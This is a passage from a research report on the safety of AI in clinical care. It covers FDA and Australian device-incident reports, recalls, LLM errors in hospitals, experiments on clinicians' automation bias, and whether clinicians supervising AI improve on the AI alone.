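Reports are also concentrated in a few products outside the Australian sample. Babic and colleagues found that fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports on AI devices, compared with about 85% for other devices. They caution that a product may appear often because its manufacturer is unusually diligent about reporting. None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, and 73% did not show whether the reporter was a health professional, which makes it hard to tell a clinician's mistake from a patient's.

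The database also does not record how often people used each device, so it cannot provide a failure rate. A device with 184 reports after ten million scans could be much safer than one with two reports after a thousand scans.

Some failures don't show up in reports about individual patients. Suppose a tool gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, and 30 of them have it. The tool greatly overestimates the risk, but no single result proves this, because a patient with an 80% chance of disease may still be healthy. Babic and colleagues also imagine triage software so unhelpful that doctors stop looking at it. The doctors would have no particular reason to report this, so the regulator would never find out.

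These gaps make it harder to assign blame, and they don't clearly favour either side. The low share of use problems is good evidence that misuse doesn't explain most reported failures. It is much weaker evidence about unreported failures, and no evidence about the LLMs that clinicians began using after the data ended in 2021.

### When "use error" hides a design fault

"Use error" identifies who made the last mistake but does not explain why they made it. One of the Australian team's cases involved software for planning radiotherapy, which aims radiation at a tumour. During the COVID-19 pandemic, someone working at home on a small laptop screen apparently clicked on the wrong function and moved the target. A later review missed the change, and the patient's first treatment irradiated the wrong place.

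This counts as a use problem, since the software carried out the command it received. But software that lets a stray click move a radiation target is a hazard, and so is an approval screen where the reviewer can miss the change. Telling the user to be more careful would leave both hazards in place for the next person. A manufacturer of radiotherapy planning software took roughly this view in two reports, maintaining that the device had worked as designed but saying it would consider making it easier to use.

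The format of an output can cause mistakes too. Babic and colleagues give the example of a tool that expresses a patient's risk of diabetes in log odds (the logarithm of the odds), the output of a common type of statistical model. A log odds of 1.1 corresponds to a probability of about 75%. Few clinicians could work this out in their heads, so they could misjudge the patient's risk even though the software had calculated it correctly. The developer could prevent this error by displaying a percentage.

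In *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), carried by Tuoi Tre News, Reuters reporters found at least 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told the FDA that "user confusion" had caused some of the incidents. It told Reuters that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm and that some of the other incidents involved problems with how data were displayed. The company said that no patients were harmed, but declined to explain fully what had happened in each case. If a confusing display misled the users, their confusion was a result of the design.

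The same disagreement can arise under the official codes. Regulators in several countries share a coding system with one category for usage problems, such as failing to use software as the manufacturer expected, and another for problems with the interface between person and device. If a clinician misreads a cluttered screen, the error could plausibly be coded under either.

The label is sometimes fair. If a patient uses expired test strips despite a clear warning, the manufacturer could have done little to prevent the mistake. A reasonable test is whether another competent person might easily have done the same thing in the same conditions. If so, the manufacturer or hospital should look for something to change in the device or the working conditions, however the report is coded. By this test, some of the 18 use problems would probably count at least partly as design problems, which further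 weakens the case against users.

### Newer reports and recalls

The number of reports has grown since 2021. Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports, filed between 2021 and October 2025, on devices that the FDA lists as using AI. At least 115 (8%) mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The other 92% cannot be attributed to users, because they include mechanical failures and reports with too little detail.

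In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the AI's contribution from other causes in 429 reports on AI devices. They judged that 108 (25%) were potentially related to AI. Another 148 (34.5%) did not contain enough information to tell, so nobody can use the reports to calculate a precise split between algorithms, hardware and people.

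More detail about an injury does not always show whether the AI or the person using it was at fault. TruDi is a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Tuoi Tre News reports that the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the roughly three years TruDi was on the market before its manufacturer added AI in 2021. Afterwards the FDA received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least ten people were injured. Most of the injury reports alleged that the system had misled surgeons about the position of their instruments. Two patients who had strokes are suing, alleging that the AI contributed to them. The system's owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence of this and that the reports only show that TruDi was in use when something went wrong. The increase is worrying, but surgeons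 may have used TruDi more often after 2021, and the FDA has not confirmed the reports.

Recalls, in which a manufacturer corrects a product or removes it from the market, are a second source of evidence. According to MedTech Dive, Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues linked 60 of 950 AI devices to 182 recalls, about 43% of which came within a year of authorisation. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors, followed by delays or loss of function. These sound like device problems, though a diagnostic error can also begin with how someone took the image.

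Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report a larger role for users in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. They followed 903 devices the FDA had authorised by August 2024, of which 43 (4.8%) had been recalled. They then looked for problems reported in MAUDE or in safety notices from 18 European countries. They conclude that use-related problems were the most common trigger for recalls.

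Their data do not show that failures come mainly from users. Usage problems had been reported for 12 of the recalled devices, software problems for 11 and problems with the output for 10. These numbers are almost equal, and one device could appear in all three. More importantly, the codes record whether anyone had reported that kind of problem with the device, not why the manufacturer recalled it. Of the 43 recalled devices, 31 had no reported usage problem, and the researchers found no reports of any kind for 22.

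Ren and colleagues also estimated that devices with reported usage problems had 3.33 times the recall rate of devices without them, after allowing for other characteristics. The 95% credible interval, the range that probably contains the true figure, ran from 0.97 to 10.71, so the data are compatible with anything from no difference to a tenfold one. Evidence was stronger for devices that combine software with hardware, which had 4.45 times the recall rate of software alone (interval 1.92 to 10.66). This fits the Australian finding that many problems with AI devices arise in the equipment around the algorithm.

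### Incidents involving language models

No comparable count exists for LLMs. Many of the models clinicians use were not built or authorised as medical devices, so the models' mistakes may never reach MAUDE. Researchers have had to rely on surveys, user feedback and hospitals' own incident systems.

ECRI, a non-profit patient safety organisation, surveyed 124 hospital executives responsible for quality, risk and safety. HIT Consultant reports that 31% had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9% said an AI error had reached a patient or influenced a decision about care. Another 35% did not know whether any errors had occurred. The tools they encountered most were AI scribes (37%), which draft notes from recorded conversations, followed by decision support in the patient record and clinical LLM chatbots (31% each). The survey covers what executives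 had noticed or heard about, so it does not measure how often any of these tools make errors.

Clinicians who use AI scribes do report faults in them. Pollet, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) analysed feedback that clinicians in a large US hospital system had submitted about an AI scribe, and concluded that transcription errors could put patients at risk. Such feedback omits any errors that clinicians missed before signing their notes.

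Incident reports from Pennsylvania are more favourable to AI. The Patient Safety Authority (2025), a state agency, searched a sample of reports for events involving AI tools, including image readers, patient monitors and dictation tools. In most of them, AI had helped to detect or prevent a problem, for example by finding something on a scan that a person had missed. Only a few reports described AI as a cause. In one type of case, a new program produced so many notifications that staff were slow to find an urgent one. The program had created that workload, so it would be wrong to blame the staff for the delay.

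The agency warns that its numbers are probably too low, because staff may not know that a product contains AI or may not mention it. A clinician might also follow a poor recommendation that nobody recognises as poor until much later. Raj Ratwani directs a human-factors research centre at the US hospital group MedStar Health and co-wrote the 2024 analysis of FDA reports. Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026) quotes him as calling the number of errors and potential safety issues with new AI technologies "staggering".

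Researchers can avoid the problem of underreporting by checking every output in a sample. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) did this for an LLM that reviewed the medicines of patients in Britain's National Health Service. The evaluators identified 178 failures in 148 patients, and a clinician rated how badly each might have harmed the patient if someone had followed the advice without further review. This kind of study deliberately leaves out the supervising clinician, so it measures how dangerous the advice was and not how much harm it did.

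### From a wrong output to a harmed patient

Assigning each incident to either the device or the user assumes that it had one main cause. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, describe a path with five stages instead. Applied to the thyroid nodule at the start of this report, it might run as follows:

1. A weakness exists before anyone uses the tool. The developer trained it on too few images of cysts.
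2. The weakness affects the output. The tool flags a harmless cyst as suspicious.
3. A person responds. The endocrinologist, who is running late, accepts the flag.
4. The response changes the patient's care. The patient goes for a biopsy.
5. The patient comes to harm. The biopsy causes bleeding, or the wait for a result causes weeks of anxiety.

Someone filing a report on this case could call it an algorithm error or a use problem, but either label would be only partly right, because the harm required both the false flag and the decision to accept it. It might also have required the overbooked clinic, and the reporting system may have no code for that.

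Patients can also be harmed when the AI's output is correct. In Pennsylvania, AI monitors correctly predicted that patients were about to get out of bed and alerted staff, who did nothing wrong but could not reach the patients before they fell.

A study in Kenya followed LLM advice through several of these stages. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 consultations at 16 primary care clinics. Most of the clinicians there were clinical officers, who are trained to diagnose and prescribe but are not doctors. The reviewers found potentially harmful advice in 115 consultations (7.8%). Clinicians appeared to adopt it fully in 25 of these and partly in 42, and did not act on it in the other 48. Follow-up found no patients harmed as a result.

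The model made all 115 errors, and clinicians stopped 48 of them. Whether the remaining 67 were failures of the device or of supervision depends largely on how those terms are defined. Experiments on automation bias show that clinicians often follow wrong advice, so a developer should expect some of them to do so. Reviewers also had safety concerns about 547 (37%) of the notes that clinicians wrote before consulting the model, and its advice reduced or removed the risk in 118 cases.

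A later trial in the same clinics found a different problem: clinicians often did not fully follow sound advice. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had issued its most serious alert. They rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 cases and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinicians followed it fully in 195 cases and partly in 573. The experts considered the clinician's response justified in 284 cases.

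In this group of cases, the users seem to have contributed more to the failures than the tools did, mainly because they made too little use of good advice. None of the 33 serious adverse events in the trial was judged related to the tool, though the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. A database of device malfunctions is unlikely to include cases where clinicians ignored sound advice, so under-reliance could be common without anyone counting it.

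Hospitals would have to record more than they usually do to find out how often each stage fails. Ordinary incident reports rarely preserve the AI system's input, output or version, or what the user saw, according to *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026). The paper proposes borrowing from surgeons' morbidity and mortality conferences, where colleagues reconstruct a case that went badly and look for causes without blaming individuals. It also proposes recording how the user responded and, where possible, how many times the tool had been used, so that a failure rate could be calculated.

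Some of this work has begun. In August 2026, ECRI (2026) extended its confidential reporting network to record and investigate AI errors in patient care. In November, it said it would work with the FDA to track how AI devices perform in hospitals, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). It is looking for US hospitals to help develop the method.

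## What do clinicians do when the AI is wrong?

In experiments, clinicians often follow wrong AI advice, and they miss some problems they find when working alone. Experience reduces the effect but does not remove it. How often this happens in ordinary care is much less certain, because most experiments used tools that were wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate.

### How a wrong output becomes a wrong decision

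Suppose thyroid software rates a cancerous nodule as benign. The mistake can affect the endocrinologist's decision in three ways:

1. The search narrows. The endocrinologist looks mainly where the software has pointed, or stops looking sooner because it has pointed nowhere.
2. The evidence looks different. With a benign rating already in mind, the endocrinologist puts an irregular margin down to a poor image.
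3. Checking seems unnecessary. Examining the lymph nodes would take time and seems unlikely to change the answer.

Researchers have tested fairly directly how an AI's suggestion affects the way clinicians search and check. They know less about how it affects the way clinicians interpret what they see.

The best evidence on how clinicians search images comes from eye tracking. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) recorded the gaze of ten breast screening readers in Britain's National Health Service, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms unaided, then assessed the same 60 six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. For cancers the tool had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI.

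The readers also fixed their gaze less often when they looked at those cancers with AI, 0.44 times a second compared with 0.47. That drop of about 6% seems too small to explain such a large fall in detection. Some readers may have looked straight at a cancer and let it pass because the tool had not marked it. Directing a reader's attention is useful when the tool is right. A 2025 press release from the RSNA, a radiology society, describes another eye-tracking study in which AI helped radiologists focus more on suspicious areas and detect cancer more accurately.

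Evidence on interpretation comes mostly from research on anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to one early piece of information. Researchers often measure it with the "weight of advice":

weight = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If a pathologist first estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50%, the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the pathologist ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

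In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts make this kind of estimate for 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with AI. Using a weighted-averaging model, they found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own earlier one. Rosbach and colleagues note that it is generally rational to give independent, well-intentioned advice about half the weight, and the AI improved the experts' performance overall. But an expert who averages moves towards a bad estimate as readily as a good one.

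A clinician can average two numbers without seeing a nodule's margin differently. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* connects over-reliance with confirmation bias, in which clinicians give too much weight to evidence that supports a presumed diagnosis and ignore evidence against it. This link is plausible, but to test it, researchers would have to record how clinicians interpreted each finding as well as their final answers.

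In a prescribing experiment, Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi found that participants checked the safety of prescriptions less when they had decision support. When the software was wrong, those who checked less made more prescribing errors.

AI can also make clinicians overconfident, which leaves them little reason to look further. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With AI, they felt more confident and found the work less demanding, even when they changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Their confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases.

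These problems may not be specific to AI. In the critical review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) discusses an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. Clinicians may be bad at discounting advice when they are unsure, in which case a second opinion from a mistaken colleague would cause similar trouble.

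### False suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI had produced, but the researchers had chosen the ratings themselves. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

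| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These very large differences combine the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment did not measure how well the radiologists would have done without one. If the inexperienced group would have rated 60% of the images correctly unaided, for example, right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40.

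The eye-tracking study does have an unaided comparison, so its fall from 71% to 39% is better evidence that AI made readers worse at finding particular cancers. More surprisingly, on normal mammograms that the tool had wrongly marked as suspicious, readers raised fewer false alarms with the tool than without it (their specificity rose from 21% to 39%).

According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the ten readers raised a false alarm on a normal mammogram when they read it unaided. When they read it again with an AI tool, which marked three areas but scored them 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, two readers raised a false alarm. The low scores may have reassured readers about something they already found suspicious. Everyone read without AI first, so they may also have judged the image differently on a second reading.

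Taib and colleagues concluded that readers may dismiss false alarms, and that developers should therefore prioritize reducing missed cancers. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* similarly notes that automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine labels a case normal. But in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced radiologists were especially prone to follow suggestions that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was.

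### Wrong answers from language models

An LLM can give fluent reasons for a wrong diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025; published in *NEJM AI* in 2026) reports a randomised trial of how doctors respond to such answers. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o.

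Half the physicians received the model's recommendations unaltered. The other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Assessors who did not know which group a physician was in scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. The physicians' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

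The average probably understates the effect of a single wrong recommendation. Three of the six cases had no planted error, so if the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some of the physicians assigned to flawed advice may never have seen any.

The trial shows that wrong advice leads to worse diagnoses than right advice. But every physician had access to the model, so the trial cannot show whether those given wrong advice did worse than they would have without AI. It also cannot show whether their training helped, since all of them had received it.

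In another study, the model made the errors itself. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, gave 28 physicians five cases each of rare blood diseases. The physicians diagnosed each case first without the model's help, again after seeing ten suggestions from ChatGPT-o1, and a final time after reading the model's reasoning. The researchers called the model's response "biased" if its list left out the correct diagnosis.

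The less experienced physicians improved with the model's help. But when the list was biased, the odds that a physician's second answer was no better than the first were about 46 times as high (95% confidence interval 6 to 5,868), and the model's reasoning did not solve the problem.

That ratio is less alarming than it looks. Yu and colleagues counted an improvement only if the physician arrived at the correct diagnosis, and a list that omitted that diagnosis was unlikely to help them do so. They also grouped physicians whose answers stayed the same with those whose answers got worse, so the ratio does not show how many physicians the model misled. The physicians rated the biased responses as less useful, but only after learning the true diagnosis, so their ratings are not evidence that they could have recognised a bad list when they needed to.

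Medical students also had trouble telling whether AI had helped them. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, asked 185 second-year students to rank possible diagnoses for a case before and after using an AI chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the chatbot as more influential than did the students whose accuracy stayed the same, so they knew it had changed their minds, but apparently not whether the change was an improvement. The study had no group that reconsidered the case without AI, so some students may have changed their rankings just from thinking about the case again.

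More students gained than lost, and newer models should improve that balance. GPT-4o and ChatGPT-o1 both date from 2024, and their successors make fewer diagnostic mistakes. In the study of blood diseases, a stronger model would have left the right diagnosis off fewer lists. Model strength matters less in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, because the researchers wrote the errors themselves to measure how physicians responded. A 2026 trial of warning signals, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used the newer ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers still had to plant the errors.

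### Does experience protect clinicians?

Experience offers some protection against AI errors, and skill at the particular task seems to matter most. In *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026) ran a simulation in which 223 physicians and nurses judged from photographs whether moisture had softened the skin around wounds. They worked first alone and then with recommendations from an image-analysis model, making 1,338 decisions in total.

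The odds of a correct decision were ten times as high when the AI's recommendation was correct as when it was wrong. For example, if clinicians were right 45% of the time with wrong advice, they would be right about 89% of the time with correct advice. Clinicians' unaided performance and experience had much smaller effects. Those who had done well unaided had 2.4 times the odds of a correct decision, and those with longer work experience had 1.9 times the odds. Overall, the AI did not clearly improve or reduce accuracy.

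*Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support* (Kücking, Hübner and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by the same group, used the same task and reported how often 210 participants agreed with wrong recommendations. Those without certified training in wound care, who had the most to gain from the tool, agreed with 46% of them, compared with 29% for those with the training (counting "not sure" as half an agreement). Participants who thought the system more beneficial also agreed with its mistakes more often.

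Similarly, in the study by Rosbach and colleagues, pathologists with more professional experience relied less on the AI, as did those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates. But relying less on the AI helps only when its advice is wrong; otherwise it is under-reliance.

In mammography, experience only partly protected readers from the AI's errors, so it would be unwise to assume that a senior clinician will catch them all. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half the images correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The NHS readers had a median of 14 years' experience, yet their sensitivity for cancers the tool missed fell by 32 points.

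### Time pressure and difficulty of checking

Rosbach and colleagues found that experts who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after seeing bad advice from the AI, at a rate of about 7%. A time limit on half of the images did not make these switches more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. The experts also gave the AI's estimate more weight when they had to hurry.

But the AI also made up for some of the accuracy that the experts lost by hurrying. Time pressure may therefore increase both the benefit of a good tool and the harm from a bad one. The evidence is thin because it comes from 28 people doing one task. Rosbach and colleagues also cite conflicting research from outside medicine, in which one study found that time pressure increased reliance on automation and another found that it reduced reliance.

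Studies also conflict on whether harder tasks increase automation bias. Human-factors researchers had mostly associated the bias with multitasking. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017), a review of earlier studies, found it in single tasks as well, typically diagnoses where the advice was hard to verify. But *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), which reports a prescribing experiment, found that neither task complexity nor interruptions affected the bias.

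The two findings are compatible if the difficulty of checking the advice matters more than the difficulty of the task. A patient may take a dozen drugs, but a prescriber can look up a warning about two of them in a minute. Sánchez suggests that this may also explain why AI has helped clinicians more with finding abnormalities in images than with open-ended diagnosis. A radiologist can check a marked area by looking at it, whereas checking an LLM's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Sánchez presents this as an untested hypothesis.

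On this view, it is particularly dangerous when the tool fails to mark a cancer on a mammogram, because clinicians can only check for missed cancers by searching the whole image without relying on the tool, which is the work it was supposed to reduce.

In one experiment, explanations did little to help clinicians check an AI model's predictions. Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians predictions from a systematically biased model. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, these predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. Accuracy was 63.9% when the predictions came with an explanation, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

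### From planted errors to real ones

Researchers plant errors because real ones can be rare. If a tool is wrong in 1% of cases, a doctor would have to work through hundreds of cases to see a handful of mistakes. Planting errors also lets researchers show two groups the same case but give one group good advice and the other bad advice, so that any difference between the groups comes from the advice.

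This makes the experiments good evidence that clinicians are susceptible to wrong advice, but poor evidence of how many patients it affects. Suggestions were wrong for 30% of the test mammograms in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, and half the recommendations on wounds were wrong. Taib and colleagues used mistakes that a real tool had made, but chose the cases so that it was wrong in 28 of 60. If a tool gave wrong suggestions for 3% of mammograms, and radiologists followed them as often as in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions would cause a tenth as many incorrect readings.

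It is unclear whether clinicians would follow bad suggestions as often if they were rarer. Participants who notice several in an hour may become suspicious, which would make the experiments understate the problem. In a clinic, a tool may be right for months before it makes a serious mistake, and by then staff have good reason to trust it. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that people are least likely to catch errors when a system has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once, and at the end of a shift. Few experiments reproduce any of these conditions.

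Other features of the experiments probably exaggerate the problem. Nobody's health depended on the answers, so participants had less reason to be careful. Those in the wound study knew they would receive recommendations, but the researchers had not told them these could be wrong. Most randomised studies of LLMs have also used written cases or structured tasks, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out. A doctor with a real patient can ask another question, repeat a test or notice later that the treatment is not working.

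Real errors may also be harder to recognise than planted ones. A researcher who plants an error can choose one that a competent doctor should notice. A model is more likely to err on misleading cases, and the features that mislead it may mislead the doctor too. Even when they worked without the tool, the NHS readers missed 29% of the cancers it had overlooked.

Limited evidence from practice confirms that clinicians sometimes act on AI errors. *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of automated readings of heart tracings that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots. When the LLM in the Kenyan clinics gave potentially harmful advice, clinicians appeared to adopt at least part of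 it more than half the time. These rates are hard to compare because catching a misread heart tracing is very different from catching a partly unsafe treatment plan.

One trial provides good evidence that its physicians were not copying an LLM wholesale. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of physicians whose patients had used a chatbot called PreA with those of physicians whose patients had not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and they did not differ significantly in diagnoses, tests ordered or treatment plans. The comparison does not show what the physicians did when the chatbot was wrong, because it covered all the notes, not just those that followed a mistake.

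## Does a clinician with AI decide better than either alone?

Clinicians who use AI usually do somewhat better than clinicians who work without it. But in most experiments that also tested the AI alone, clinicians using it did no better than the AI, and often did worse. A hospital deciding whether to buy a tool mainly needs to know whether its clinicians improve with it. To decide whether a clinician should approve every output, the hospital also needs to know how accurate the tool is alone.

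### The break-even point

Supervision makes a system more accurate only if clinicians correct more errors than they introduce. That condition, which lay behind the ethical objection to mandatory supervision, can also be written as a test of the clinician's judgement. Let *a* be the share of outputs the AI gets right, *r* the share of its wrong outputs that the clinician rescues by finding the right answer, and *s* the share of its right outputs that the clinician spoils. Supervision raises accuracy only if:

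*r* / *s* > *a* / (1 − *a*)

Suppose an AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. The clinician changes 10% of the right outputs to wrong answers (90 cases) and corrects 24% of the wrong ones (24 cases), which leaves 834 right answers. To do better than this AI alone, the clinician would have to correct wrong outputs at more than nine times the rate at which they change right ones, because the AI is right nine times as often as it is wrong. This clinician's ratio is 2.4, which is too low even though it seems to reflect decent judgement.

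If the same clinician would have been right 75% of the time without the tool, a study comparing clinicians with and without it would correctly report a gain of about eight percentage points. But the study would not show that the clinician had made the tool's answers less accurate.

The required ratio rises steeply as the AI improves, because there are more right outputs to spoil and fewer wrong ones to rescue.

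| AI accuracy | Ratio *r*/*s* must exceed | Highest tolerable *s* if the clinician rescues 24% of errors | Highest tolerable *s* if the clinician rescues every error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 6.0% | 25% |
| 90% | 9 | 2.7% | 11% |
| 95% | 19 | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.24% | 1.0% |

Correcting an AI's mistake is also harder in some tasks than in others. If a tool answers only "benign" or "malignant", a clinician who rejects a wrong answer is left with the right one. With an open-ended diagnosis, the clinician can correctly reject the AI's answer and still choose another wrong one.

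The condition treats all errors as equally harmful. In the example, supervision removes 24 errors and adds 90, so patients are better off only if the average error removed would have done more than 3.75 times as much harm as the average error added. Supervision probably would not meet that standard if it caught tiny, slow-growing cancers but led to unnecessary operations.

To do better than the AI, a clinician needs information the AI lacks, such as what a nurse learns by asking whether a patient has stairs at home. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models this using information overlap, which is how much evidence the person and the AI share, and "correlation neglect", which is people's tendency to treat two opinions as independent when they rest on the same evidence. For instance, if an endocrinologist and a thyroid tool both misread the same blurred image, their agreement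 adds little evidence but may feel like confirmation. In the model, when overlap is high, the best decisions come from either the person alone or the AI alone, never from the person with AI assistance.

### Experiments with written and simulated cases

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an early trial, run in late 2023, in which 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, and the other half had only those resources. Graders who did not know which group a physician was in scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

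The physicians gained little from access to GPT-4, even though the model alone outscored them. Their median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% with conventional resources only, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%, and after adjustment it scored 16 points above the physicians who used only conventional resources (95% confidence interval 2 to 30).

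The score for GPT-4 alone comes from only three runs through six cases, so its interval is wide. The researchers had also refined their prompt in advance, whereas the physicians had to work out what to ask on their own, and more than a quarter of the physicians had used an LLM at most once before.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether a better way for physicians and AI to work together would help. They used the same cases and scoring with 70 physicians about a year later. Their customised version of GPT-4 analysed each case, then listed where it agreed and disagreed with the physician and commented on each diagnosis. Some physicians saw the AI's analysis first, while others gave their own answers before seeing it.

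Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on average, compared with 75% for those who had not yet seen it. The second group's average rose to 82% after they saw the analysis. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not statistically different from the assisted physicians' scores.

These physicians gained more than those in the earlier trial, but the AI alone had a similar median score in both (about 90% and 92%), so a stronger model does not explain the difference. Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design, which is plausible. However, the physicians in the later trial also had more experience with AI, and the procedure required them to paste in the whole case, so a badly worded question was less likely to lead to a poor answer.

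Among physicians who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12. This is good evidence that the AI helped the physicians. It does not show that they did better than the AI alone, because it compares their answers only with their own earlier ones. Everett and colleagues also caution that a safety assessment would need to consider how severe such declines were as well as how often they happened.

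The AI also did not always give an independent second opinion. In a sample of cases where it received the physician's answers along with the case, its supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. An AI that repeats a physician's ideas has less to add.

Written cases also give doctors facts they would normally have to elicit. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, 13 Spanish family doctors instead interviewed patients played by an AI voice, in 260 consultations based on 40 deliberately difficult cases. In 140 of the consultations, a separate AI assistant listened and suggested diagnoses. After adjustment, doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of assisted consultations and 62.3% of unassisted ones. Their first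 choice was right in 57.0% of assisted consultations and 47.8% of unassisted ones, a difference that could have been due to chance. Unassisted doctors could not look anything up, so the benefit might be smaller in an ordinary clinic. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, assisted doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis first in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). Doctors who never saw the suggestion made the same mistake in 19 of 47 (40%), so many of the shared mistakes probably came from misleading cases rather than from copying the AI.

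The trial's counts give rough rescue and spoil rates for first-choice diagnoses. The AI's leading suggestion was right in 89 of the 140 assisted consultations, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 73 of those, so doctors spoiled 16 (18%). They were right in 79 consultations overall, so they rescued only 6 of the AI's 51 errors (12%). To do better than the AI alone, they needed to rescue its errors at more than 1.7 times the rate at which they spoiled its right answers. By comparison, the doctors who could not see the AI's suggestions were right in 14 of the 47 consultations where it was wrong (30%).

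These numbers are small, and the comparison may overstate the AI's performance because the AI could mark more than one diagnosis as highly likely. The researchers found no clear difference between assisted doctors and the AI alone (odds ratio 1.24, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 3.44).

They also found that AI raised accuracy by 44 percentage points in the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 8 in the easiest. It makes sense that doctors would benefit most where they struggle, but the method probably exaggerates the pattern. The researchers rated a case as hard if unassisted doctors did badly on it in the same trial. Some of those doctors would have done badly by chance, so the assisted doctors would appear to do better even if the AI had no effect.

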